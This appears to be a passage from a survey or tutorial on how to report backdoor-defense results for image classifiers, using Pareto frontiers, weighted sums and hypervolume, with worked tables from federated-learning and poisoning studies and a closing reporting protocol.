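Here $\Delta_A$ is the loss of clean accuracy that an engineer would accept for a drop of $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ in attack success. If the engineer would give up 3 points of accuracy to lower ASR by 100 points, $\alpha$ is 100/103, or about 0.971 (misprinted as 0.967). Each point of ASR then counts as much as 0.03 points of accuracy.

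The formula applies the exchange rate from one acceptable trade to every other trade. It therefore counts losing 1.5 points of accuracy to lower ASR from 100% to 50% as equally acceptable. An engineer might well refuse that trade, because a backdoor that works half the time can still do serious harm.

The CIFAR-10 results show how a weighted sum can skip the most useful settings. Resistance here is the share of training data an attacker must poison for the backdoor's success rate to reach the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

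| Clean accuracy | Share the attacker must poison | Poisoned images out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 0.006% | 3 |
| 87.2% | 0.015% | 7 or 8 |
| 74.5% | 0.056% | 28 |
| 46.9% | 0.624% | 312 |

Losing 2.1 points of accuracy makes the attacker poison two and a half times as many images, which many engineers would accept. But a weighted sum of accuracy and this share would always select either the first row or the last, a model that is wrong more than half the time. (The objective that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose uses ASR at a fixed poisoning rate instead, and may not have this dent.)

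If the sum uses the logarithm of the share, each of the four rows is best at some weight. The choice of scale can therefore change which settings a weighted sum is able to find. The frontier contains the same four rows on either scale, because dominance depends only on which values are higher.

### When the attacker can also change settings

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their changes to a central server. A dishonest participant can send changes that plant a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, looked for settings for the honest participants that make this harder. They considered 24 combinations of learning rate, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and number of passes through the data in each round. Testing each combination with every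 pairing of four attacks and five server rules (four defenses and plain averaging) takes 480 training runs.

They also used NSGA-II, a search algorithm modeled on evolution. It starts with a group of settings, favors those that no other setting in the group dominates, and combines and alters them to make the next group. It also favors settings whose results are far apart, so that the search covers the whole frontier. NSGA-II found nearly the same frontiers as the full search with about half the computation.

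The attackers could see the honest participants' settings and adjust their own. For the frontiers, Lachnit and Karame used a quick attacker, who tunes each setting separately. They then picked one combination of settings for the honest participants and also tested it against a thorough attacker, who tunes all settings together. The table compares this combination with the settings from the original attack papers for four pairs of attack and server rule. All figures are percentages, and the clean accuracies for the new combination are those under the thorough attacker.

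| Attack and server rule | Clean, original | Clean, new | ASR, original | ASR, new, quick attacker | ASR, new, thorough attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, FoolsGold | 85.4 | 85.5 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 72.8 |
| Chameleon, plain averaging | 88.9 | 84.7 | 72.3 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| DarkFed, Bulyan | 81.0 | 81.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| FCBA, FoolsGold | 82.9 | 85.2 | 39.4 | 22.1 | 23.5 |

Against A3FL and FCBA, the new settings did better on both clean accuracy and ASR, even though the attackers had adapted to the new settings, so the original settings were not on the frontier. Against Chameleon, the new settings lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points but reduced ASR almost to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. That loss of accuracy would be acceptable under a 5-point limit but not under a 3-point limit. DarkFed's ASR was already close to 10%, so there was little room to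 reduce it.

Lachnit and Karame describe the quick attacker as a close approximation of the thorough one. That is true of three rows in the table, but for A3FL the thorough attacker's ASR was 20 points higher. Anyone relying on the A3FL frontier would expect the backdoor to work about half the time, but a more careful attacker could make it work almost three quarters of the time.

The recommended combination is also a compromise across attacks and server rules. With plain averaging and the quick attacker, a different combination had an average ASR 5.4 points lower and clean accuracy 16.3 points higher. A defender who knows the server rule should therefore look at the frontiers for that rule. The attack is harder to know in advance, so the defender needs a combination that does reasonably well on all of those frontiers.

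### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarizes a whole frontier as a single number. With two measurements, it is the area between the frontier and a reference point, which represents a result too poor to be of interest. For settings sorted from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest, and a reference point with clean accuracy $a$ and robust accuracy $r$, it is

$$\text{hypervolume} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-a)(R_i-R_{i-1}), \qquad R_0=r$$

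For a single setting and a reference point of zero, this is just the product of clean and robust accuracy.

The reference point can determine which method wins. In the next table, Light and Heavy are two settings of one method, and a rival method has one setting with 90% clean accuracy and 48% robust accuracy.

| Reference point (clean, robust) | Light and Heavy | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | **0.456** | 0.432 |
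| 70%, 30% | 0.034 | **0.036** |
| 80%, 40% | 0 | **0.008** |

With a reference point of zero, most of the hypervolume represents models that nobody would use. A better reference point is the lowest clean and robust accuracy acceptable for the application. If one frontier is at least as good as another everywhere, its hypervolume is at least as large for any reference point. The choice of reference point can therefore change the winner only when the frontiers cross.

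Hypervolume also favors methods tested at more settings, because an extra setting can increase the area but never reduce it. Zimmer and colleagues' 66 selective settings would have an advantage over the six constant ones even if the new method were no better.

### Cost, crossing curves and unequal tuning

The most practical objection to frontiers is the amount of computing they require. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 459 models in their two searches, 99 to find accurate settings and 360 to find resistant ones. On CIFAR-10, at 8 to 10 minutes per model, that is about 70 hours on one graphics processor, or 8 hours on the nine they had. On ImageNet, where one model took 170 minutes, the searches could have taken 1,300 hours if they had not stopped unpromising runs early.

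Many defenses take less compute to sweep. Adding noise or compressing images needs no retraining, so each new setting requires only another round of attacks. Researchers can also start with a weak attack, since a stronger one can only lower robust accuracy. They can drop a setting if its clean accuracy is lower than another setting's and its accuracy under the weak attack is already lower than the other's under the strong attack. Testing just three noise levels was enough to show that 0.07 was a poor choice.

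A second objection is that frontiers often cross, so there is no winner. The crossing point is still useful to someone who has to choose. Schneider and colleagues compare two backdoor attacks that can each target any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their own attack gives similar classes similar triggers, and the simpler one uses a random trigger for each class. With small patches as triggers, the ASRs were:

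| Poisoned images | Their attack | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | **80.1%** | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | **95.5%** | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 95.7% | **100%** |

The better attack depends on whether the attacker can poison 5,000 images or 8,000. An average over the three budgets would put the new attack far ahead and hide its loss at the largest budget.

Frontiers are also less helpful with more than two measurements, because fewer methods dominate one another. If the measurements were independent, about four of 20 methods would be on the frontier with two measurements and about seven with three. A researcher can set minimums for the less important measurements and plot the other two.

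Leaving out the extra measurements can be misleading. Lachnit and Karame built their frontiers from clean accuracy and ASR during the attack, but they also report how long the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. For A3FL with FoolsGold, the ASR of 72.8% makes the new settings look weak as a defense. However, under those settings the backdoor's success rate fell below 50% within 8 rounds of further training, compared with 994 rounds under the original settings.

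Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10's training data to check whether resistant settings harm rare classes. They found that the settings lowered accuracy on cats. Average clean accuracy would hide much of that loss, since cats are only a tenth of the test set.

The most serious objection is that a frontier can look better simply because its author spent more effort on tuning. Lachnit and Karame reviewed 15 papers on backdoor attacks in federated learning and found that attackers' settings varied much more than those of honest participants, which often seemed to be arbitrary defaults. In the paper on A3FL, the honest participants' learning rate fell sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant, the ASR after the attack was about 42% lower, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

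Composite scores have the same problem, but it is easier to see on a frontier that shows every setting tried. The best remedy is to give each method, including older defenses and the attack itself, the same number of trials. Researchers then have to tune methods with more adjustable parameters without extra trials.

### A reporting protocol

A paper that proposes a defense could follow these rules:

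1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, and say which inputs each measurement counts.
2. Print clean accuracy and ASR or robust accuracy for the undefended model and for every setting tested, including dominated ones.
3. Adapt the attack to each setting, and give every defense the same number of trials.
4. Choose settings on separate data, then report the final results with their standard errors.
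5. Plot the frontier, with the straight lines that mixing existing models can reach.
6. Say where frontiers cross, and give the exchange rate at which the leading settings tie.
7. If the paper also uses a limit on lost accuracy, a composite score or hypervolume, explain the choice of limit, weights or reference point and show whether another reasonable choice changes the ranking.
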